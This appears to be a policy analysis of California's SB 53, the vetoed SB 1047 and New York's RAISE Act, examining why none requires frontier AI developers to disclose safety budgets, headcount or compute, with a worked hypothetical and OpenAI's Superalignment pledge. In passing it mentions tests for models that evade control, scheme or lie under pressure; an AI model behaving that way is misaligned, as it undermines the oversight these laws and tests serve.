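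Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. Large developers are liable if they:

- fail to publish or submit a required document, or if the document does not comply with the act;
- make a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fail to report an incident;
- fail to comply with their own frameworks.

The $1 million penalty limit is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. SB 1047 would have based the limit on the cost of training the model, which could have made it more than ten times as high. SB 53's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must publish and report but face no civil penalty under that clause if they fail to.

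A large developer could halve its safety team without penalty, as long as the cut did not break a commitment in its framework, prevent a required filing or make a published statement false.

### Whistleblowers and the safety staff

Members of a safety team are likely to be the first to know if it is too small. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from reporting certain problems, or punish them for doing so, whether they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

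The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The July bill covered every employee and required only a catastrophic risk or a violation. It also protected outside firms that supplied safety-related services, and their staff. Bommasani and colleagues had raised the possibility of covering contractors, which they thought would improve accountability at some extra cost. They had also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports of risky conduct that violates company policy but breaks no law.

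The final wording may not protect a researcher who reports that her team needs twice as many people. A staff shortage is not itself a violation, so she would have to connect it to a serious danger or to a promise in the company's framework that the company was not keeping. A finance manager who knows what the company spends on safety is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside SB 53's definition who report violations, but it would not protect the manager for disclosing a low budget that broke no rule.

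Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee who complained every month and share complaints and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except that a complaint isn't shared with anyone it accuses. An employee could use this channel to bring a staffing problem to the board if they believed in good faith that it indicated a serious danger or a violation.

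The protections against retaliation are fairly strong. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case is pending and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. From 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymized annual report on the disclosures reviewed.

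The act does not require developers to disclose how much money, staff or computing power they devote to safety. Related terms appear in the text for other purposes. "Computing power" and "revenues" determine which companies the act covers, "personnel" refers to officials at Cal OES, and the passages on cost, funding and the workforce concern CalCompute.

The definition of a covered employee does, however, describe something close to a safety team. Developers must inform these employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice in every workplace and making sure new and remote employees receive an equivalent, or by writing to each covered employee at least once a year and obtaining an acknowledgement. A developer that uses the second method needs a list of the people responsible for these risks, unless it writes to everyone it employs.

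The number of names on that list would be a rough count of safety staff, because the list might include a security engineer who handles incidents for an hour a week and leave out a researcher who studies how to supervise future models. Developers do not have to give the list or the count to the state or anyone else.

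## New York's RAISE Act, as passed and as amended

New York enacted its frontier AI law in two stages, and the second replaced nearly everything in the first. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It applied to developers based on how much they had spent on training, and it barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The chapter amendment of March 2026 repealed that text and replaced it with an article modelled on SB 53, adding a registration requirement and a fee that California does not have.

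The final text requires large developers to tell the state who owns them, but not what resources they devote to safety.

### The bill of June 2025

The June bill defined a frontier model partly by its cost. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A model also counted if it was made through knowledge distillation, which means using a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model with similar abilities, and the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

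The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Any company with a conventionally trained frontier model met the spending test, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million. The test therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. If each distilled model cost $6 million, for example, a company would have had to train seventeen before the law applied to it.

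A company near the threshold would have had to track its total training costs. Like the threshold in SB 1047, this total measured the cost of building models, not of safety work.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm": death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Large developers had to publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary. Another article under the same title, also on Mondaq, lists what the protocol had to contain:

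- reasonable protections and procedures to reduce the risk of critical harm;
- cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access and misuse;
- a detailed account of testing, including whether the model could evade control and whether someone could modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model;
- compliance requirements specific enough for a reader to tell readily whether the developer had followed them;
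- an explanation of how the developer would meet its duties under the act;
- the senior personnel responsible for compliance.

No item on this list requires a developer to state a budget, a head count or an amount of computing power. The rule that a protocol's requirements be checkable might have led indirectly to some numbers, but only if a developer chose to include staffing among those requirements.

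The bill required developers to test whether a model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying it in New York, and barred deployment if it did. The bill did not quantify "unreasonable". Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, these included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The same article says developers had to keep protocol records for five years and give unredacted versions to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

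It also lists an annual audit by an independent third party, and the California committee that analysed SB 53 in July 2025 described New York's bill as including audits. Both descriptions are second-hand. The B in the bill's number, S6953-B, indicates that its sponsors had amended it at least twice, so the audit clause may come from an earlier version than the one that passed. The final law does not require an audit.

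### The governor's objection and the new article

When Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and Davis Polk's *new york joins california regulating development frontier ai models* describes their passage as a condition of her approval. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

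Her objection fits some parts of the June bill better than others. The bar on unreasonable risk set no clear limit, and a company could have tested a model for years without knowing whether a court would agree with its judgement. But the coverage thresholds were already exact numbers. The amendment made the law less specific in one respect, because it removed the requirement that outsiders be able to tell from the protocol whether a developer was following it. The quoted passage concerns the clarity of developers' obligations and does not mention trade secrets or what kind of information developers should disclose.

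Federal politics may also have made California's wording attractive. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul signed the bill about a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". A law close to California's is easier to defend against the complaint that every state has its own rules. In the signing announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul similarly described the two laws as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

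The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed the entire June article and replaced it with a new one under the same number, Article 44-B of the General Business Law. It also moved the effective date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to 1 January 2027. Counting from 19 December, the ninetieth day was 19 March 2026, so the June text seems to have been due to take effect eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it.

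| Matter | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; distilled models above $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, with no cost test and no rule on distillation |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included |
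| Scale of harm | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| People named | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Three contacts, given to DIGIT |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No bar |
| Reportable incidents | Include events that only increase the risk of harm | Mostly events that have already hurt someone |
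| State access to unredacted documents | On the record-keeping terms above | Developers keep them for five years; no clause gives the state access |
| Registration and fee | None in the accounts cited above | Both, for large frontier developers |

The change in coverage removed the only part of the law that depended on a developer's own spending. It also appears to exempt a company that spends $6 million to copy most of a frontier model's abilities into a smaller one through distillation, unless training the smaller model itself takes more than 10^26 operations.

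Several other changes reduced what the state would learn. An unredacted protocol could have shown officials a staffing commitment omitted from the public version, and near-miss reports could have shown whether a developer was catching problems early.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, nevertheless said at the signing that it "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways". His claim has some support, since New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports and gained an office dedicated to the law. Unlike California's law, however, New York's has no whistleblower clause. An employee who wanted to report an understaffed safety team would have to rely on rights under other laws, which New York's law leaves intact.

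### Duties under the final law

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework that "describes in detail" how it "handles" ten subjects. These match California's ten, from capability thresholds to internal governance, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject and does not demand detail. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* overlooks this difference in the opening words when it calls the two laws' required frameworks identical.

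The difference could matter for the clause on internal governance practices. If a framework states only that management reviews the staffing of the safety teams every year, New York's Attorney General could argue that it does not describe in detail how the company ensures that people carry out its safety processes. That argument would be stronger under New York's law than under California's, but a developer could supply the missing detail without giving a number.

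Developers will presumably publish one framework for California and New York, since most offer the same models in both. If they do, New York's wording will in practice also determine how much detail readers in California get.

The framework may differ less from the protocol than its new name suggests. One commentator quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* saw many conceptual similarities between the two, though he thought the framework emphasized assessing and mitigating risk more. A company that had begun drafting a protocol in 2025 could probably reuse much of it.

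New York's transparency report for a new model must cover the same items as California's, including a summary of how involved outside evaluators were. The other recurring duties differ somewhat between the two states.

Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. According to the National Law Review, guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer may propose another reasonable schedule, but DIGIT must agree to it, whereas in California the developer only has to inform the state.

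The word "any" means that developers must summarize only the assessments that exist, and the article sets no minimum number. A developer with a small team that completed one brief assessment in a quarter would send one brief summary. An official who compared several companies' summaries over a year might get a rough idea of which companies were working harder, but would have to guess at their staffing. DIGIT may pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. New York's public records law does not apply to the summaries.

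**Incident reports.** All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

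The 72-hour deadline for incident reports puts some pressure on staffing. The National Law Review advises developers to prepare an escalation procedure with backup personnel. A company with one overworked incident specialist could easily miss the deadline, even if it would have met California's 15-day one. The report covers the same four points as California's.

DIGIT's annual report on incidents, due from 1 January 2028, will also include any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report must leave out information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

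### Penalties

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These penalties apply to the same four kinds of violation as California's. Hochul's deal with the legislature lowered the penalties from those in the June bill. Private parties cannot sue under the article, and a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

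These penalties are small for these companies. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.015% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The total could grow if a developer committed many violations, but the article has no rule for counting them. A framework that stayed out of date for six months might be one violation or several.

The state is nonetheless preparing to enforce the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Lawmakers have also proposed a successor bill, RAISE Act 2.0, which would apply the same maximum penalties to each day of a violation. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could then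 cost $90 million. The bill would also restore spending as a basis for coverage, extending the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

### The disclosure statement

Under section 1428 of the General Business Law, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The codified section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, has the same wording as the amending bill.

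Most of the statement consists of names, addresses and contacts, but the rules on owners are more demanding. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private or closely held company, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did so in the preceding five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement needs to list only owners of 50% or more.

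Ownership disclosures will vary widely between companies. A privately held start-up with a series of large investors might have to name a dozen funds, companies and founders, past and present. Google's statement would presumably name only its parent, Alphabet, because Alphabet is publicly traded. An investor with a 30% stake would be named if the developer were privately held but not if it were publicly traded.

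This information could help the state find out who controls a developer and who might profit from a hasty release. It concerns where some of the company's money comes from, not how much the company spends on safety. The items the statute specifies include no resource figures, not even the revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer.

The contact persons are also a weaker substitute for the senior personnel whom the June bill required developers to designate as responsible for compliance. A contact person is responsible for receiving inquiries and could be an outside lawyer or a junior member of the policy staff.

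A developer must renew its statement early if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. The sale of a 6% stake in a private developer would probably require a new filing, but the departure of most of its safety researchers would not, because the statement includes no information about them.

DIGIT's public list of filers will omit contact persons' details. The article does not make clear whether the list will include owners. The article's exemptions from the public records law cover incident reports, internal-use assessments, and reports that DIGIT passes to other agencies, but do not mention disclosure statements. Members of the public could therefore try to request a statement under that law, although its general exceptions might still protect parts of the statement.

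A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 for a full year, about a third of the maximum for a single first violation of the main duties. A developer that does not pay its assessment can be ordered to pay the amount owed. The Attorney General might also treat a missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which would expose the developer to the larger penalties.

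The article does not set out a procedure for stopping an unregistered developer, although the ban on operating without a statement looks more severe. A state spokesperson declined to say what New York would do about companies that did not register, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *纽约推出 AI 监管新规，OpenAI、Anthropic 需 72 小时内上报安全事故*.

### The portal and the fee

Large developers must register through New York's online portal by 1 January 2027. The National Law Review describes three steps: a company sets up access, confirms that its representative may act for it, and submits the required disclosure information. The guide lists no questions beyond the statutory ones. It advises companies to involve their finance staff in registration and notes that assessment payments need attention, but gives no formula for calculating them.

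DIGIT was still hiring as the deadline approached. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes him as the office's first full-time hire. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the law. The state research centre that Hochul launched in November will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks.

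The state budget provides $10.4 million to implement the act, for computer systems and a team to oversee compliance, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. The administration had not decided how many people the office would eventually employ.

Developers will bear the cost of administering the law. Section 1428 directs the department to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for its operating expenses, direct and indirect. A pro rata charge normally works like this:

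**developer's fee = cost of administering the law × (developer's size ÷ combined size of all large frontier developers)**

The section does not define size. It could mean revenue, computing power or the number of frontier models, or the department could simply divide the bill equally. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the annual cost is $10.4 million and five developers share it, with revenues of $60 billion, $25 billion, $10 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion. An equal division would charge each of them $2.08 million. A division by revenue would charge the largest $6.24 million and the smallest $104,000. (The revenues are invented, and some of the $10.4 million may be a one-time expense.)

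New York's rules for other industries are more explicit. The provision on insurers, reproduced by CounselStack, divides the department's costs in proportion to the premiums each company received in the state during the previous calendar year. Banks receive four quarterly bills based on the department's estimated budget, then a final bill that corrects for its actual expenses, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. The department may well use a similar billing cycle for AI developers, but it cannot divide costs by premiums, because AI companies do not collect them.

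If the department based its fees on revenue or computing power, developers would have to report that figure to the state. The figure would reflect the size of the whole business, and the fee would not depend on how many safety researchers a company employed.

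## What the filings reveal about a developer's safety resources

A state official who read every document that California and New York require would learn which dangers a developer tests for, who owns it and what serious incidents it has reported, but not how many people it employs on safety. SB 1047 would not have required developers to disclose that number either.

### The three measures side by side

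| Matter | SB 1047 (enrolled bill, vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Governance | Senior personnel in charge; yearly signed statement on how an officer verified compliance | One of the ten subjects | One of the ten subjects; three contacts for DIGIT |
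| Outside evaluation or audit | Independent audit every year, published with redactions | Summary of outside evaluators' involvement | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; include events that only raise the risk of harm | 15 days; mostly events that have hurt someone | 72 hours; same events as SB 53 |
| Internal-use summaries | None; the developer keeps its own assessments | To Cal OES, normally every three months | To DIGIT, normally every three months |
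| Financial or ownership data | None filed | None | Owners of 5% or more if private, 50% or more if publicly traded |
| Money spent on safety | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Staff working on safety | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Computing power used for safety | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Silberman and Craig (2025), writing for the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, list mandatory third-party audits among the controversial provisions of the broader proposals California considered in 2024. For judging a developer's safety resources, the audit requirement is the largest difference between those proposals and the enacted laws, since an auditor with access to unredacted records might have noticed an understaffed safety team. The enacted laws instead require summaries that cover outsiders' effort, not the developer's own.

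SB 1047's near-miss reports would have been a weaker sign of effort, because a large number of them could result from either good monitoring or a badly controlled model.

On internal use, the enacted laws give the state more than SB 1047 would have, though the public never sees the summaries.

### What the published frameworks contain

The frameworks are public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in its comparison, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and complained that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. None of these three complaints concerned missing staff or budget figures.

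OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, runs to 20 numbered pages and gives no figure for safety staff, spending or computing (OpenAI, 2026). The company uses it both as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI mentions allocating its own resources once, in the chapter on information security, where it says its security programme takes a risk-based approach "to allocate resources effectively". It does not specify which resources. In the one-page chapter on responsibility for risk management, OpenAI states that two of its companies "maintain internal governance structures and practices" designed to meet legal requirements and to ensure that staff carry out the framework's processes. This nearly repeats the governance clause in the statute. For more detail on how it decides to deploy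 a model, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, the older policy that it maintains alongside the new document.

OpenAI's framework gives one clue to staffing. It lists "27/7/365" incident response among its security measures, evidently meaning 24 hours a day. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at work continuously takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, though a company with staff on call at home could manage with fewer. The framework also mentions a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness and a Safety Advisory Group, but a reader can't tell from it whether the Head of Preparedness has five subordinates or a hundred.

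In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind warns that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk". Eliciting a capability means getting a model to show what it can do, with better prompts, added software tools or more computing power. The company designs its tests conservatively to account for this.

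The company makes an exception for AI research itself, where it does not expect any other group to try much harder than it does. Outsiders have no way to check this comparison of resources. In the chapter on risk management, the company says it seeks to apply "appropriate" computing power when it tests a model, but it does not say how much, how many testers it uses or how many weeks they spend. Version 3.1 also added a governance section, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The commentary adds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

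xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 sets numerical limits on test results (xAI, 2025). xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The sections on benchmarks, risk assessment and safeguards give no figures for the staff or computing power behind these tests. xAI also says it designates "risk owners" responsible for mitigating particular risks.

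xAI also lists four kinds of information that it "may publish". They include the percentage of its code that its own models write and the results of surveys of its employees about future developments in AI. A company that can measure what share of its code comes from machines could probably estimate what share of its computing goes to safety, but that figure is not on the list.

**Anthropic.** Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to the announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and explains how the company tests its models, protects their weights and responds to incidents. That description does not mention staff, budgets or computing power. The Future of Life Institute rated the framework as comparatively detailed and credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation"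 in its tests for autonomous research and for scheming. Experts can judge how hard testers pushed a model and infer effort from the quality of that work, but this depends on how much of it a company publishes.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, one written to comply with the law and one that sets out the company's own policy. Anthropic describes its own policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary and says it may differ from what regulation requires. Whether a state can enforce a promise could therefore depend on which document contains it. An Attorney General might argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a frontier AI framework, because the statutes define the term broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The company would answer that it has designated a different document as its framework, which seems the more natural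 reading.

### A staffing cut, filing by filing

Consider a large developer with 40 safety staff that gives safety 10% of its research computing. Over one quarter it cuts the team to 20 people and the share to 4%. Its framework promises to test every model before release and to hold a monthly meeting of a risk committee, but gives no resource figures, and the remaining staff keep both promises. (The company and its numbers are invented.) Its filings would change as follows:

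- The framework could stay exactly as it was. The company would need to rewrite it only if it described something that no longer existed, such as a separate team for biological risks.
- The transparency report for the next model might look much the same. If the company releases five models a year and its staff work 46 weeks, the old team had 368 person-weeks for each model and the new one has 184. The testers could run the same list of tests with half as many attempts at each. If they dropped some tests altogether, a careful reader who compared the new report with the previous one might notice.
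- The summary of outside evaluation could even improve. A company that dismisses testers and hires an outside firm to do part of their work has more third-party involvement to describe.
- The confidential summaries of risks from internal use would shrink if the team completed fewer assessments. An official who had seen six assessments in one quarter and three in the next might ask why, but the company does not have to volunteer the reason.
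- No incident report would follow from the cut itself. A smaller team might also discover incidents later, or not at all, and California's 15 days run from the discovery.
- New York's disclosure statement would change only by accident. If one of the three contact persons was among those who left, the company would probably have to renew the statement with a new name.

If the company's website still advertised a safety team of 40, the Attorney General could treat that claim as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company could fix this by deleting the claim.

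An attentive official or reader might become suspicious if a developer's assessments got shorter, but could not tell whether the developer had cut staff, changed its method, or had less to report that quarter.

### If the framework had promised 10%

The result would be different if the company had put a number in its framework, such as a commitment to use at least 10% of its research computing for safety in every calendar quarter. The following analysis is a reading of the two texts, not settled law.

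Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer is liable to a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amendment to the RAISE Act, uses the same words. In the first full quarter at 4%, the company would be in violation in both states, provided New York's law is in force by then. Losing 20 employees would still be lawful, because the company's commitment in the framework covers computing power but not staffing.

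Proving the violation would be harder, because neither law requires the company to measure or report the share. The evidence would be in internal records of who used which chips, so an employee would probably have to come forward. California's whistleblower clause should protect a safety employee who did, because missing the promised 10% would violate the act.

The penalty might not deter a company that needed the chips for something else. If the company spends $2 billion a year on research computing, moving 6% of that to other work frees $120 million. A first violation in each state would cost at most $2 million in total, less than 2% of the amount freed.

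The exact wording of the promise would matter. If the company had promised 10% over each calendar year and made the cut on 1 July, its average for the year would be 7%, assuming its total computing use stayed constant. Arguably it would not break the promise until 31 December, when the year's figure became final. It could revise the framework in early December and claim never to have missed a target. The Attorney General might reply that the company had stopped implementing its framework in July.

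#### Revising the promise

A simpler option for the company is to change its framework, which both laws allow. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's approval or have to give advance notice.

Suppose the company adopts a framework on 1 March that promises 4%, and makes the cut the same day. It has until 31 March to publish the new framework, so its website could still show the promise of 10% until then. The statutes do not settle which version binds the company in the meantime. The Attorney General could argue that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, or that leaving the old figure online misleads the public about whether the company is following its framework. A cautious company would publish the new framework before making the cut.

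If the company instead made the cut on 1 February and revised the framework on 1 March, the new version would not obviously excuse the February cut, since neither text makes a revision retroactive. If the promise were quarterly, the company could argue that no quarter had ended before the revision.

The laws do not specify what a justification must contain or how convincing it must be. "Our testing software has become more efficient, so we need less computing power" might well be enough, but it would have to be honest. If internal messages showed that managers had moved the computing power to meet a product deadline, the Attorney General could argue that the justification was a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A company that gave the deadline as its reason would meet the honesty requirement.

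The laws also don't define "material". Lowering the promise from 10% to 4% would surely count, but lowering it to 9.5% might not. The company could lower it by half a point every quarter, reach 4% in three years, and argue that no single cut required an explanation. But a court might well consider the cuts together.

Developers already revise their frameworks often. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, roughly seven to nine months apart. OpenAI has built the 30-day rule into its procedure. It presents material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publishes the changes and its reasons in a log. A developer could lower a resource commitment through the same process as any other edit.

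Even so, a number in the framework would do some good. The company could still lawfully make the cut, but readers would see that the promise had fallen from 10% to 4% and could judge the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures companies cannot quietly abandon their safety commitments. This is fair for commitments written into a framework, but a company could still quietly cut staff or computing power that its framework never mentioned.

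### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI publicly promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this problem over the next four years.

The pledge was more specific than anything in the company's current framework, but it was still ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023. The team might have expected to use 20 units throughout the four years. Or the company might have meant the equivalent of 20 units for one year, spread over four years, which is 5 units at a time. If OpenAI's total capacity later grew to 400 units, the team would have 5% of it under the first reading and 1.25% under the second.

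Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no numbers. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing anonymous people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. These accounts agree and make a shortfall likely, but outsiders would need the company's records to tell how large it was.

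If SB 53 and the final RAISE Act had been in force at the time and had covered OpenAI, none of the required filings would have included the Superalignment team's share of computing power. The transparency report for a new model would have summarized the tests on that model, while the team mostly studied how to control future ones. Confidential summaries of internal use would have dealt with risks from models OpenAI was already using.

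The clause on following one's own framework would probably not have applied either, because OpenAI made the pledge in an announcement on its website. An Attorney General would have had to use the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, which applies wherever a company makes them. A promise is not false merely because the company later breaks it, so the state would have needed to show that in July 2023 OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise, or that it later repeated the claim knowing the team was not getting the chips.

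Leike might have had some protection in California if he had reported the problem to the Attorney General before resigning. Someone who studied loss of control plausibly counts as a covered employee, but a broken promise in an announcement is weak evidence of a violation or of a specific and substantial danger.

If OpenAI had copied the pledge into its framework, the state would have had a better case. But the pledge ran for four years, until July 2027, so in May 2024 the company could have replied that it planned to provide most of the computing power later. An Attorney General could have argued that refusing the team's requests showed that OpenAI was not implementing its framework, but a court might have preferred to wait until the four years were over. A pledge with yearly or quarterly amounts would have avoided this problem.

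OpenAI's current framework contains no such promise, so a similar shortfall now would not breach it.

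## Why none of the laws asks for safety budgets, headcount or compute

The most likely reason the laws don't ask for safety budgets, headcount or compute is that nobody formally proposed it. SB 53 does not seem to have had a clause on safety spending at any stage, and neither the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act nor the main versions of SB 1047 contained one.

Legislators therefore never had to explain the omission, so the reasons have to be inferred from what they and the lobbyists said about other disclosures. The most convincing explanation is that the drafters started from documents that leading companies already published, which rarely included such figures, and that strong industry opposition gave them little reason to ask for more.

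### Never proposed, or proposed and struck?

The evidence is best for SB 53. Before the July 2025 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the bill with its proposed changes marked. None of the changes added or removed a requirement to disclose a figure for safety spending, staff or computing power.

By September the bill was much weaker, and the committee listed thirteen ways it had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". These included dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and simplifying the disclosures. None of the thirteen changes involved figures for safety budgets, headcount or compute.

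That list also helps explain why legislators removed the audits and softened the framework, which the bill's text does not explain. They made both changes as concessions to opponents, although the committee does not say which opponent asked for which change.

Someone may still have suggested that developers disclose resource figures, whether in a private meeting, at a hearing or for an early version of the New York bill. But a formal amendment to SB 53 on this subject would probably have appeared in some form in the committee's two analyses.

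### Turning company practice into law

Both legislatures said they were building on what companies already did. The findings in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* described published frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily. The July version of California's SB 53 had a similar finding about safety protocols and the results of risk assessments.

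Supporters of SB 53 argued that companies already did much of what it would require. In a letter quoted by the committee, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Another supporter, quoted in the July analysis, called the bill's requirements minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily.

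A drafter who used company frameworks as a model would have found danger thresholds, tests and security measures, but probably no safety budget, which helps explain why the laws don't ask for one. OpenAI gave a rare public figure in 2023 when it promised computing power for safety work, but the promise covered only one research team.

Legislators were willing, however, to require more than companies usually publish when someone had made the case for it. Both laws require companies to report incidents to the state and to send it regular summaries of risks from internal use, and New York also requires them to disclose who owns them. The California expert report argued for several kinds of disclosure, but not for disclosure of safety resources.

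New York's finding could support asking for figures. The legislature said that not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information, and called for "standardized, and objective disclosures". A count of safety staff, with a common definition, would be easier to compare between companies than descriptions of how each one handles governance, but the legislature did not extend its argument to such figures.

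### Regulating risk management and leaving its cost to the company

Legislators may also have thought that companies should set their own safety budgets, as long as they managed the risks. The committee wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. The committee did not apply this reasoning to budgets, so the connection is an inference.

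The committee's choice in July 2025 supports this explanation. It worried that a bill focused on testing and mitigation might not make AI systems fully transparent, so it chose to add capability thresholds, partly because outside experts could test a model against the same thresholds and check what the developer had reported. Outsiders cannot check a budget that way. But the committee was also proposing annual audits, and an auditor with access to payrolls and computing records could have checked a budget.

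A wish to leave spending decisions to companies explains why neither state set a minimum for safety spending. It is a weaker explanation for why neither made companies disclose their spending, because disclosure leaves them free to spend what they like. A developer that has to publish a safety share of 3% can lower it to 2% the next year, as long as it publishes the new figure.

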